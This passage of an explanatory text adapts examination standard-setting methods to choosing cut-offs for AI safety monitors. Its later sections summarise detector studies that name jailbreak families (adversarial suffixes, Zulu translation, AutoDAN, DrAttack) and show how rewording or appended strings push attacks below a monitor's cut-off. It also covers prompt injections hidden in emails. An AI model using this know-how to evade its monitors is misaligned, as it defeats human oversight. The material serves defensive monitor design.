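$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

This is the same sigmoid function that probes use. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

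Suppose a test has six questions, and a judge says yes to the first four and no to the fifth. We can find the borderline candidate's ability by assuming they have exactly a two-thirds chance of answering the fourth question correctly. That question has a difficulty of 0.3, so the ability is $0.3+\ln 2\approx 0.99$. The table compares this with the result if the board defines "likely" as a 50% chance.

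| Question | Difficulty | Chance of success, response probability 0.67 | Chance of success, response probability 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 92% | 86% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 86% | 75% |
| 3 | −0.2 | 77% | 62% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 52% | 35% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 35% | 21% |
| Expected score | | 4.1 | 3.3 |

In the bookmark method, judges read through questions ordered from easiest to hardest and place a bookmark where a borderline candidate is no longer likely to answer correctly. The pass mark is the sum of that candidate's chances of answering each question correctly, not the number of questions before the bookmark. It therefore depends on how the board defined "likely" before the judges met. The same bookmark produces a pass mark of 68% if "likely" means a two-thirds chance and 55% if it means a 50% chance. Judges given the 50% definition should place the bookmark later, which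 would cancel out the difference, but only if they really distinguish an even chance from a two-thirds chance.

An essay question appears in the booklet once for each point a candidate can earn, since earning 3 points is harder than earning 2. The judges usually discuss their bookmarks and move them over several rounds, and the board typically takes the median. Zieky and Perie call the bookmark method the fastest of those that use judgements about questions. But it requires data on each question's difficulty, while Angoff's judges can work before anyone has taken the test.

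### Judging people instead of questions

In the borderline-group method, which Zieky and Livingston proposed in 1977, judges who know the candidates pick out those whose skills are on the border between adequate and inadequate. The pass mark is the median test score of this group. The method suits teachers and supervisors, who are more used to judging real people than to estimating probabilities.

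Suppose the judges name nine people, who score 48, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 67 and 91. The median is 61 and the mean is 63. The person who scored 91 probably doesn't belong in the group. The method uses the median because a score like this affects it less than the mean. Without the 91, the median would fall to 60.5 and the mean to 59.5.

Few candidates are borderline, so the group can be very small. Judges may also put candidates in it because they don't know them well enough to place them elsewhere. If the group's scores are spread over most of the scale, the judgments are flawed, perhaps because the judges had different standards in mind or judged something the test doesn't measure.

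The contrasting-groups method avoids the search for borderline people. The judges sort candidates into qualified and unqualified, ideally without knowing their scores, and the board works out the share of qualified candidates at each score level. In this example, the judges assessed ten candidates from each range of scores:

| Score | Candidates judged qualified, of 10 | Share after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
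| 46–50 | 3 | |
| 51–55 | 5 | 40% |
| 56–60 | 4 | 53% |
| 61–65 | 7 | 67% |
| 66–70 | 9 | |

The share of qualified candidates should rise with the score, but chance makes it dip at 56–60. The board can smooth it by averaging each range with its two neighbours. The smoothed share reaches 50% at a score of about 57, which is the pass mark if passing an unqualified person is as bad as failing a qualified one. If it is twice as bad, the board should set the pass mark at about 63, where two thirds of candidates are qualified. Zieky and Perie advise choosing the smoothing method before collecting the data, so that nobody can accuse the board of picking one that gave the pass mark it wanted.

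When candidates produce essays or similar work, judges can sort the work instead of the people. In the body-of-work method, they read each candidate's answers to the whole test without knowing the score. They start with about 30 sets of answers from across the scale. If, for example, every judge places all work below 46 points in the lower category and all work above 60 in the higher one, the pass mark must lie between 46 and 60. The judges then read another 20 to 30 sets from that range, where extra judgements are most useful.

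### Contrasting groups as an ROC problem

The contrasting-groups method gives the board two distributions of scores, one for qualified candidates and one for unqualified candidates. Plotting the share of qualified candidates who pass against the share of unqualified candidates who pass, at each possible pass mark, gives an ROC curve.

The rule for choosing the pass mark is also the cost rule for calibrated probabilities. If passing an unqualified candidate is $k$ times as bad as failing a qualified one, a candidate should pass when the chance of being qualified is above

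$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

Zieky and Perie suggest a way to find $k$, how many times worse a wrong pass is than a wrong fail, without asking anyone for a number. A judge imagines 100 people, 50 of them qualified, who must all pass or all fail. If the judge would fail them, they imagine a group with more qualified people, and keep adjusting the mix until they can't decide. A judge who can't decide at 80 qualified and 20 unqualified people thinks 20 wrong passes are as bad as 80 wrong fails, so $k$ is 4.

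For an example with smooth curves, suppose unqualified candidates' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50, qualified candidates' scores have a mean of 70, and both have a standard deviation of 10. The AUROC is 0.92. If 80% of all candidates are qualified, the best pass marks are:

| How bad a wrong pass is, compared with a wrong fail | Share qualified at the pass mark | Pass mark | Unqualified candidates who pass | Qualified candidates who fail |
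|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 53.1 | 38% | 5% |
| Twice as bad | 67% | 56.5 | 26% | 9% |
| Four times as bad | 80% | 60.0 | 16% | 16% |

The proportion of qualified candidates matters here just as the base rate does for a monitor. Suppose the board picks 100 qualified and 100 unqualified candidates for its study, draws a curve of each group's scores and sets the pass mark where the curves cross, at 60. Youden's index would give the same cut-off. Among real candidates, 80% of whom are qualified, that pass mark is the best choice only if a wrong pass is four times as bad as a wrong fail, a ratio nobody on the board chose.

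Choosing candidates by score, as in the earlier example with ten from each range, doesn't cause this problem, because it changes how many candidates the judges see at each score but not the share of candidates at that score who are qualified.

Zieky and Perie think the contrasting groups method has the strongest theoretical basis and is the only one that lets a board estimate how often it will make each kind of error. They suggest at least 100 candidates in each category as a reasonable goal. If only 10% of candidates are unqualified, a board would need to judge a random sample of about 1,000 to find 100 unqualified candidates.

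The estimated error rates are only as accurate as the sorting, because the labels "qualified" and "unqualified" are opinions. A teacher judging writing skill may, for instance, be influenced by a pupil's handwriting or punctuality. The method also excludes people who have never seen the candidates work, such as employers and community leaders. These people can still say which questions a school leaver should be able to answer, which can be a good reason to choose Angoff's method or the bookmark method for a graduation test that needs wide public support.

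### Hofstee's compromise

A panel can agree on a pass mark that turns out to fail most of the candidates. Willem Hofstee's method, from the early 1980s, prevents this by asking the judges about pass marks and failure rates together. Each judge gives four numbers:

- the lowest acceptable pass mark, even if everyone failed
- the highest acceptable pass mark, even if everyone passed
- the lowest acceptable failure rate
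- the highest acceptable failure rate

Suppose the averages are 55 and 70 for the pass mark and 5% and 25% for the failure rate. On a graph of failure rate against pass mark, the board draws a straight line from the lowest pass mark with the highest failure rate (55, 25%) to the highest pass mark with the lowest failure rate (70, 5%). It then adds a curve showing the percentage of candidates who would fail at each pass mark. The curve rises as the line falls, and the board sets the pass mark where they cross.

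If candidates' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, the crossing is at a pass mark of about 60.6, where 17.5% of candidates fail. If a harder test lowers the mean to 65, the pass mark falls to about 57.3 and the failure rate rises to about 22%. The method therefore lowers the pass mark for a harder test, but not by enough to keep the failure rate the same.

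Sometimes the line and the curve don't meet. With a mean score of 50, about 69% of candidates would fail even at the lowest acceptable pass mark, so no pass mark satisfies the judges. Cizek describes this as a worrying feature of the method. But the missing intersection does show the board that the judges' expectations don't fit the candidates, or that the test is much harder than intended.

In C. H. Beuk's method (1984), each judge gives only two numbers, a pass mark and an expected pass rate. If the average pass mark wouldn't produce the average expected pass rate on the actual results, the board adjusts both until they match. It makes the larger adjustment to the number the judges disagreed about more.

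Boards can use Hofstee's method alone, but Margolis and colleagues describe it as a check on Angoff's. The judges see the failure rate their ratings would produce, compare it with the limits they named, and can revise their ratings. This check has limits for licensing examinations because, under a rule that Cizek and colleagues quote, boards should base the required level on what the job demands and should not adjust it to control how many people pass.

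### What boards have to document

Under the 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a board had to document its reasons for a pass mark and the procedure that produced it. Cizek and colleagues quote that edition, which was replaced in 2014. Three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and test specialists publish the *Standards* jointly.

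For a panel of judges, the record had to cover:

- how the board selected the judges, and their qualifications and experience
- what training and instructions they received
- whether they reached their decisions independently, and how they may have influenced each other if not
- how closely they agreed

The 1999 edition also called for two measures of the test's precision. One is the standard error of measurement near the pass mark, which describes how much a candidate's score varies by chance. An average for the whole scale isn't enough, because a test can be precise for strong candidates and imprecise for borderline ones.

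The other figure is the share of candidates who would get the same result if they took the test twice. Zieky and Perie point out that 50% agreement is no better than tossing a coin. When most people pass, chance alone can produce much higher agreement. If a board passed a random 90% of candidates each time, 82% of them would get the same result twice. Readers therefore need the pass rate to interpret this figure.

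The 1999 edition also recommended that, where feasible, boards use data to set pass marks that separate categories with distinct meanings. The data should show how test results relate to a relevant outside measure, such as performance at work. Boards still need panels because such data are often missing.

Zieky and Perie also want boards to keep every judge's ratings from every round, all the data the judges saw, and the judges' evaluations of the process. If officials later change the panel's recommendation, the record should include their reasons, so that a reader can tell which part of the pass mark came from the experts and which from policy. They recommend checking the results after the first examination, for example by comparing them with candidates' course grades, and being willing to start again if the pass mark does more harm than good.

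## How far judged pass marks can be trusted, and how the methods apply to monitors

Even if a board documents every step of its procedure, another panel, or the same panel using another method, might have set a different pass mark. Specialists have argued since the 1970s about how much this matters.

### Glass's charge

Glass makes the fullest attack on pass marks in *Standards and Criteria* (1976), the monograph behind his 1978 article. His simplest objection is that "eight out of ten correct" means little unless you know how hard the questions are. Two questions on an American reading test asked second-grade pupils to pick out a spoken word spelled with "ir". Of these pupils, 88% could tell "girl" from "goal" and "grill", but only 56% could tell "firm" from "form" and "farm".

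Angoff's method answers this objection, because the judges estimate the difficulty of each question. But Glass also denies that there is a point where competence begins. He argues that whatever minimum typing speed one sets for secretaries, some slower typist will be doing the job. He compares minimal competence to the "minimal lethal dose", an idea that toxicologists dropped because no dose kills every animal of a species while a slightly smaller one kills none.

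Glass makes the same complaint about cost-based cut-offs. Someone has to say how much worse one error is than the other, and people will disagree, so he thinks the method only postpones the arbitrary step. The objection also applies to the cost rule for monitors, but the rule makes the disagreement visible, so people can work out how much it matters.

According to Cizek, James Block and James Popham replied that such judgements needn't be capricious. For example, a minimum driving age of 17 is no more correct than 18, but there are good reasons to prefer either to 10 or 40, and other people can check those reasons.

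Glass accepted that some arbitrary decisions are necessary, but he wanted fewer of them because they can do a lot of damage. In 1975 a Florida school district replaced its definition of intellectual disability, an IQ below 75, with one that required pupils to fall below several cut-offs at once. Few pupils did, so in September large numbers moved into ordinary classes whose teachers had no training or materials for them. After a chaotic month, the district went back to the old definition. Glass would have reduced the share of pupils in special classes from 10% to 7% or 8% and watched what happened before going further.

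### What would make a pass mark valid

Kane (1994), in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, separates two assumptions behind a pass mark: the score must correspond to the level of performance that the board described, and that level must suit the decision. The first assumption fails if a board describes a safe nurse well but chooses a score that many unsafe nurses reach. The second fails if the description requires skills that nurses don't need, even if the score matches the description exactly.

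Kane's framework uses three kinds of evidence:

- **Procedural:** the board chose suitable judges, trained them and followed a sensible method.
- **Internal:** the judges' ratings are consistent, and repeating the exercise would give a similar pass mark.
- **External:** the results agree with other information about the same people, such as their grades or their performance at work.

The first two kinds of evidence are better at exposing a bad pass mark than at confirming a good one. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017) quotes Kane's warning that inconsistent results don't justify any conclusion, but consistent results aren't compelling evidence of validity. Likewise, a poor procedure can invalidate a result, but a sound one can't guarantee that the result is valid. External evidence can do more, although the measure used for comparison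 may have its own faults. An article in The Bar Examiner, a magazine about licensing lawyers, leaves the final decision to policymakers even when all three kinds of evidence are available.

### Can judges do what the methods ask?

Angoff's method assumes that judges can estimate how borderline candidates will perform. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested this by asking 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own pupils (724 in total) would do on each question of a 50-question science test. The estimates were better for the class as a whole than for borderline pupils, but not very accurate for either. Most panels know less than these teachers did, because they have to imagine candidates they have never met.

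In an earlier study, Impara and Plake found that teachers were good at judging which questions were harder but poor at judging how many pupils would answer them correctly. Their judgements resemble the scores of a monitor that ranks cases well but is badly calibrated. Poor calibration is a serious problem for Angoff's method, because the pass mark is the sum of the judges' estimates. If every judge overestimates a borderline pupil's chances by 5 percentage points on each of 50 questions, the pass mark will be 2.5 questions too high, however many judges there are.

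The choice of method can matter even more. Glass describes an experiment by Barbara Andrews and J. T. Hecht in which the same eight judges set a pass mark for a 180-question professional examination using two methods. In Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would reject. In Robert Ebel's method, they sort questions by difficulty and relevance and estimate a success rate for each group. The judges' pass mark was 46% correct with Nedelsky's method and 69% with Ebel's.

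Glass estimated that 63% of candidates would pass by the first standard and 7% by the second. He had no actual scores, so he assumed a normal curve with an average of 50% correct. The gap would still be large on an easier examination. If the average were 67% with the same spread, about 95% would pass by the first standard and 44% by the second.

According to the National Academies, Richard Jaeger compared many such studies in 1989 and found little consistency between methods, even when the conditions seemed identical.

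### The dispute over the National Assessment

The longest argument about judged cut-offs concerns the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 and reports results only for groups. In 1990 its Governing Board introduced three achievement levels, Basic, Proficient and Advanced, to describe what pupils should be able to do. Critics found serious faults in the first set of cut scores, and the Board set them again in 1992.

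The 1992 panels used Angoff's method for questions with right or wrong answers. For longer answers marked on a scale, they picked real answers that looked borderline. NAEP puts all questions on one scale, so the cut score for a level should be about the same whichever questions the judges look at. The table shows the cut scores for the Basic level in fourth-grade mathematics.

| Questions used to set the cut score | Cut score | Pupils at or above it |
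|---|---|---|
| Easy | 187.4 | 82% |
| Hard | 205.8 | 66% |
| Multiple choice | 190.8 | 80% |
| Short answer | 218.3 | 52% |
| All right-or-wrong questions | 210.4 | 61% |
| Longer answers | 266.5 | 6% |

The change of method may explain part of the gap between 61% and 6%, but the results for multiple-choice and short-answer questions differ by 28 percentage points even though the judges used Angoff's method for both. For Proficient in the same grade and subject, however, the two question types gave almost identical cut scores. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the differences, including higher expectations for written answers, but according to the National Academies they still had no definitive one after more than 20 years.

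A National Academy of Education panel concluded in 1993 that NAEP's cut scores were indefensible and that Angoff's method required judgements that were virtually impossible to make. The panel also compared the levels with outside evidence, including teachers' ratings and college admission tests. Education Week (1993) reported that in all but one comparison, the outside evidence showed more pupils reaching the levels than NAEP's results did, so the cut scores looked too high.

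Mark Reckase, who helped to run the panels, answered that teachers do complex tasks every day and that complexity only means judges need training. These judges had been trained and were confident that they had done the task well. But confidence is weak evidence, and Impara and Plake's teachers made inaccurate estimates even though they also had plenty of relevant experience.

The Board's actions strengthened the critics' case. When panels set levels for the 1996 science test, very few pupils reached Proficient and almost none reached Advanced. The National Research Council's *Grading the Nation's Report Card* (1999) reports that a committee of the Board then recommended resetting seven of the nine cut scores to values it considered reasonable, without documenting its process. One group of science educators declined to write descriptions for the new levels because the questions at those scores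 didn't fit the Board's general definitions. A second group described what pupils at those scores could do, so the levels no longer served their original purpose of defining what pupils should know.

The National Research Council called the process "fundamentally flawed" and recommended replacing it, though it admitted that no alternative had clearly proved itself. It also advised the Board to emphasize changes in the percentages from one test to the next, much as Glass had proposed. According to Education Week's *NAGB Will Keep Achievement Levels* (1999), the Board replied that Angoff's method was "state of the art" because other test developers used it, but that doesn't show that judges can do the task. Disputed results also recurred, and NAEP Validity Studies' *Alternative Approaches to Setting Performance Standards* (2021) mentions "unreasonable" ones from the 2009 science test.

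The 2017 evaluation by the National Academies was less critical than the earlier reviews. It found the 1992 procedure well documented and in line with the knowledge of the time, but the judges' cut scores varied considerably, and the Board had not resolved this before publishing results. It also differed from the earlier reviews on external evidence, finding that the share of pupils at Advanced was broadly in line with the share reaching high benchmarks on international tests and Advanced Placement examinations. This agreement shows only that NAEP's levels are about as demanding as those benchmarks, which may also rest on judgement.

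The National Academies advised against setting new cut scores for now, mainly because this would interrupt the trend record. They recommended checking the descriptions and revising them to match the existing scores. By law, the levels are used on a trial basis until a federal official finds them "reasonable, valid, and informative to the public". The National Assessment Governing Board's *Response to Evaluation of NAEP Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017) acknowledges that they were still on trial in March 2017, after about 25 years of use.

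### How much a repeat would differ

The usual formula for the standard error of a panel's pass mark breaks down once the judges have discussed their ratings. In 1992 the testing company ACT avoided this problem by splitting each panel into two groups, which worked on different but comparable sets of questions. If their cut scores are $A$ and $B$, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{|A-B|}{2}.$$

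The average for Basic in fourth-grade mathematics was 211, with a standard error of 1.87. The National Academies add and subtract two standard errors to get a 95% range of 207 to 215. The range for Advanced in fourth-grade reading is 257 to 293.

Two groups are too few for such ranges, however, because they might agree by luck, which would make the standard error far too small. If cut scores from different groups follow a normal curve, a range of two standard errors either side of the two groups' average contains the long-run average only about 70% of the time. Combining all nine cut scores in each subject gives steadier standard errors of about 3.6 points for mathematics and 5.2 for reading. Pupils' mathematics scores have a standard deviation of about 40 points, so an error of 3.6 points would change the share of fourth-graders at Proficient from 18% to roughly 16% or 20%.

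That is small next to the effect of question type in the table. Both groups used the same methods on the same mix of questions, so the standard error doesn't include any variation from changing the method or the mix. A pass mark can therefore be quite repeatable across panels and still depend heavily on the method or mix of questions chosen beforehand.

Even when the pass mark is fixed, candidates near it may pass one day and fail the next. A candidate whose true level is one standard error of measurement above the mark gets the same result on two sittings only 73% of the time.

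For a monitor, the equivalent of a second sitting is the same request in different words. Suppose that rewording changes scores in the running example by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that this is part of the overall standard deviation of 1. At a cut-off of 2.33, two wordings of a harmless request get the same result 99.1% of the time, but flagging a random 1% of requests each time would already give 98% agreement. Of the harmless requests that raise an alarm, only about 56% would do so again after rewording. An operator should therefore measure consistency among the flagged cases.

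### A panel for a monitor

None of the studies of AI monitors discussed so far used a standard-setting panel. The adaptation of examination methods to monitors described below has not been tested on a real monitor.

An ROC curve is drawn from cases that someone has already labelled, so an operator can't use it to decide what counts as harmful. It also doesn't show how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a stricter policy counts ten times as many requests as harmful, but the score distributions for harmful and harmless requests don't change and a miss is still as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The best cut-off in the running example then falls from 2.17 to 1.25. An operator can't work out which policy is right by collecting more scores.

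A panel would start by describing the borderline transcript, the mildest one that should trigger an alarm. For a cyberattack monitor, this might be a request for a working exploit against named software from someone who gives no sign of having permission. Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity request already provide part of this description. The panel should include people who know attacks and people who do legitimate security work, who will face most of the false alarms.

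The judges would then label transcripts without seeing the scores. A judge who knows that a transcript scored 4 may look harder for signs of harm, which would make the monitor seem better than it is. Two groups could label separate sets of transcripts, and the operator could calculate a cut-off from each set to see how much the cut-offs differ. The operator could also compare the labels with external evidence that is better than examination boards usually have, such as cases where investigators later confirmed misuse, or attacks written by paid testers, whose intentions are known.

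Finally, the judges would choose one of a few cut-offs after seeing the consequences of each. The table shows these for a million cases in the running example.

| Cut-off | Cases flagged | Harmful cases caught, of 100 | Cost of a miss this implies, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | about 22,800 | 69 | 1,530 |
| 2.24 | about 12,600 | 60 | 840 |
| 2.50 | about 6,300 | 50 | 440 |
| 2.80 | about 2,600 | 38 | 210 |

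Few people can say offhand whether a miss is as bad as 400 false alarms or 800. They may find it easier to decide whether catching ten more harmful cases justifies 6,300 more false alarms, which is the choice between cut-offs of 2.50 and 2.24. Kramár and colleagues informally did something similar when they raised the weight on misses after seeing how many attacks their probes missed. A panel would make such a change openly and record its reasons. The operator could then test the chosen cut-off without acting on its alarms, to avoid a surprise like the one in Florida.

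### A Hofstee compromise

Hofstee's method can combine the judges' limits into one cut-off. Suppose their average answers are that the cut-off should be between 2.0 and 2.8 and that the monitor should flag between 0.5% and 3% of cases. In an examination, a higher pass mark fails more people. In a monitor, a higher cut-off flags fewer cases, so the line has to slope the other way. It runs from a cut-off of 2.0 with a flag rate of 0.5% to a cut-off of 2.8 with a flag rate of 3%:

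$$\text{flag rate} = 0.5\% + 2.5\%\cdot\frac{c-2.0}{0.8}.$$

The line meets the monitor's actual flag rate at a cut-off of about 2.24, where the monitor flags 1.25% of cases and catches 60% of harmful ones. If a million cases came in each day and each reviewer could read 72 alarms a day, the operator would need about 174 reviewers to read every alarm. Judges who hadn't seen this staffing figure might regret accepting flag rates of up to 3%.

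The method has a worse flaw when harm is rare. Nearly all flags then come from harmless cases, so the detection rate barely affects the cut-off. A monitor that gave harmful requests the same scores as harmless ones would get the same cut-off of 2.24.

An operator could fix this by asking the judges about acceptable detection rates instead of cut-offs, so they wouldn't have to judge numbers on an unfamiliar scale. Suppose they would accept a true positive rate between 50% and 70%, with the same limits on the flag rate. A line from 70% detection at a flag rate of 0.5% to 50% detection at 3% crosses the ROC curve at a cut-off of about 2.18, where the monitor catches 62% of harmful cases and flags 1.45% of all cases. The useless monitor's curve never meets this line, so the operator would learn that no cut-off is acceptable.

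### Where monitors differ from examinations

An examination board can have judges assess ten candidates from each range of scores and estimate roughly where most become qualified, but ten transcripts per range are too few when harm is rare. At a score of 3.09 in the running example, one transcript in 100 is harmful, so judges would have to read about 1,000 transcripts near that score to find ten harmful ones. Even then, their estimate of the harmful share could easily be off by a third. It takes less work to label known attacks and ordinary traffic separately, then combine the two score curves with an estimate of the base rate.

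The rarity of harmful transcripts also makes the borderline-group method dangerous. Judges would collect transcripts that only just break the rules and set the cut-off at the group's median score. If that median were 1.25, halfway between the averages for harmless and harmful cases, the monitor would flag over 10% of harmless traffic. Most transcripts that score 1.25 are completely harmless, because harmless traffic is so much more common.

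Angoff's method and the bookmark method need questions that judges can read, and a probe's score isn't built from questions. Transcripts sorted by score would be a poor substitute for the bookmark booklet, because a judge reading up from the lowest score would still see almost nothing but harmless transcripts well past any sensible cut-off. The methods fit better when a language model scores transcripts against a written checklist. Judges could then estimate how likely a borderline transcript is to meet each point, although they would probably make the same kinds of error as Impara and Plake's teachers.

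A candidate who studies to pass an exam usually becomes more competent, but an attacker who rewords a request to lower its score is still asking for the same harmful help. Suppose a harmful request scores 2.6 on average, with the same variation of 0.3 between wordings. Each attempt has an 82% chance of raising an alarm at a cut-off of 2.33, but the chance that at least one of five independent attempts gets through is about 64%. A panel that labels only first attempts would therefore overestimate how well a cut-off works against persistent attackers.

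Attackers also complicate the rules on documentation. Telling candidates the pass mark does not harm an examination, but revealing a monitor's exact cut-off helps an attacker who can estimate its scores. An operator could publish how it chose the judges, what they counted as borderline and how closely they agreed, but give the cut-off only to outside auditors.

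## How changes in traffic move the error rates

An operator chooses a cut-off using one set of cases, but the monitor then scores whatever users send it. If this traffic differs from those cases, which researchers call a distribution shift, the FPR and TPR can change even if the monitor and the cut-off stay the same.

### Three changes in the running example

Suppose the operator has set the cut-off at 2.33, where 1% of harmless cases raise an alarm. The table shows the effect of three separate changes in traffic.

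| Change | FPR | TPR | Alarms per million cases | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 57% | about 10,060 | 0.57% | 0.96 |
| Harmless scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | about 34,000 | 0.17% | 0.92 |
| Harm becomes ten times as common | 1% | 57% | about 10,560 | 5.4% | 0.96 |
| The mean harmful score falls from 2.5 to 1.0 | 1% | 9% | about 10,010 | 0.09% | 0.76 |

Scores on harmless traffic might rise because more users start asking about network security for their jobs. Reviewers would then have more than three times as many alarms to read, without finding any more harm. The false positive rate grows by a larger factor at stricter cut-offs. The same rise in scores would multiply a rate of 5% by 2.5 and a rate of 0.1% by almost 5.

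The operator can bring the FPR back to 1% by raising the cut-off to 2.83, but the TPR then falls to 37%, because harmless scores are now closer to harmful ones. If harmful scores had also risen by 0.5, the new cut-off would have restored both rates.

When harm becomes more common, FPR and TPR stay the same at a fixed cut-off. Precision rises almost tenfold, even though the monitor now misses about 430 harmful cases per million, up from 43. A false-alarm budget leaves the cut-off unchanged, but the cost rule lowers it from 2.17 to 1.25 if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Staying at 2.17 would produce a total loss equal to 386,000 false alarms per million cases, compared with 211,000 at 1.25.

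Harmful scores might fall because attackers have found a new way to phrase their requests. The monitor then misses 91% of harmful cases, but the number of alarms drops by only about 50 in 10,000. Chance typically moves this count by about 100, so an operator who watches only the number of alarms would miss the change. Resetting the cut-off on recent harmless traffic wouldn't help, because the harmless scores haven't changed.

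A tenfold increase in harm is almost as hard to detect from the alarm count. It raises the count by 5%, and a rise of only 0.02 in the scores of harmless traffic has the same effect.

Real shifts often combine these changes. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, for example, very long prompts caused more false alarms in some probes and more missed attacks in others.

If the scores still separate harmful from harmless cases, the operator can move the cut-off, but if they no longer do, the ranking has failed and the operator needs a better monitor. AUROC helps to distinguish these two situations, although a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful cut-off within a strict budget.

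### Cut-offs set on tidy prompts

Gao's cut-offs for AgentDojo went over budget when the user tasks changed. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied the same problem on a larger scale, with detectors for jailbreaks. Four of their detectors use a model's internal workings:

- **MTK** compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts, and looks for unusual patterns.
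- **GradSafe** compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model, with those for known safe and unsafe prompts.
- **HiddenDetect** looks for signs of refusal in the model's activations.
- **A linear probe** learns to separate MTK's harmless and malicious reference prompts.

The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable a stretch of text is, so it mainly catches strings of nonsense. Tehabsim and colleagues ran all five detectors on 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They set each cut-off so that 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, scored above it. They then applied the cut-offs to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. The table shows the share of these prompts that raised an alarm.

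| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

If scores were normally distributed, MTK's rates would correspond to a rise of 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations in the scores for harmless inputs. The rise of 0.5 in the running example is near the low end of that range.

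A cut-off based on 200 examples is imprecise, so some of the excess could be chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would push the measured rate above about 9% only one time in 20, and 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher than that. The team also set MTK's cut-off on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, and the FPR was lower than with the Dolly cut-off, so the source of the prompts mattered as well as their number.

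Dolly prompts got lower scores than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because the harmless reference data included other Dolly prompts, so these detectors had in effect learned that Dolly prompts are harmless.

The results were similar on WildChat, where 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little, so the excess doesn't seem to come from a few mislabeled attacks.

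### What resetting the cut-off achieved

Tehabsim and colleagues then set the cut-offs on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on different ones. MTK's FPR was now between 3.2% and 5.4%, close to the target. Cut-offs also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly.

But the detectors now caught fewer attacks. Averaged over twelve families of jailbreaks, MTK's TPR fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. The linear probe's TPR fell from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. At the original cut-offs, the detectors had caught many of the attacks only by raising far more false alarms than the budget allowed.

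The averages also hide large differences between attacks. The table shows some of MTK's results with the new cut-offs. SAA adds a specially chosen string of characters to a harmful request, Zulu translates the request into Zulu, AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates, and DrAttack splits the request into parts.

| Attack and model | AUROC | TPR at the 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| SAA, Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
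| SAA, Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| SAA, Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu, Llama 2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN, Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| DrAttack, Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |

If the scores for attacks and harmless prompts followed normal curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.942 would correspond to a TPR of about 73% at an FPR of 5.4%. The actual TPR is only 11.4% because the SAA attacks on Llama 2 all have very similar scores. Lowering the cut-off slightly raises the FPR to 7.6% and lets MTK catch all of them, so nearly all the attacks score just below the original cut-off. They still outscore over 92% of harmless prompts, which makes the AUROC high.

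Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure rather than a ranking failure. But the cut-off was already set correctly for a budget of 5% false alarms, so an operator could catch these attacks only by accepting more. Other detectors did fail at ranking. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama 3, which means it nearly always scored the attacks lower than harmless prompts.

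The SAA prompts in the original data all contained the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues also built a set of 850 different requests with the added strings. Adding the strings reduced the share of requests that MTK caught from 93.5% to 11.2% on Llama 2 and from 96.9% to 0.7% on Llama 3. The strings moved most of the scores below the cut-off without making the requests any less harmful.

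They also replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts shaped like SAA attacks and reset the cut-off. On Llama 3, MTK's TPR for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average TPR for the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the TPR for SAA and cut the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding examples of a new attack can therefore make a detector worse at catching old ones, so an operator has to check every family again.

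At a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama 3 caught 17.4%, despite having the highest average AUROC, 0.962. Windowed perplexity caught every SAA attack at this budget on three of the four models, but at most 17.1% on average across all families. It could therefore be a useful addition to an internal detector.

Newer and larger models may behave differently, and the attackers in this study used published prompts without trying to evade the detectors. The TPRs measure the share of attack prompts detected, whether or not the attacks succeeded. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 responses that an automated test had counted as harmful, and only three contained harmful help that someone could act on.

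### Prompt injection, where no cut-off helps

Moving a cut-off achieved even less in a study of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three publicly available detectors, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each cut-off so that 1% of 399 harmless standalone prompts scored above it.

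Biswas then applied the cut-offs to 778 harmless emails and tables, and to 150 documents that ended with a hijacking instruction, such as to translate the model's answer or write it in code. These instructions were harmless in themselves, but they would take the model away from the user's task.

To see whether a better cut-off would help, Biswas also reset each one so that only 1% of the harmless documents exceeded it.

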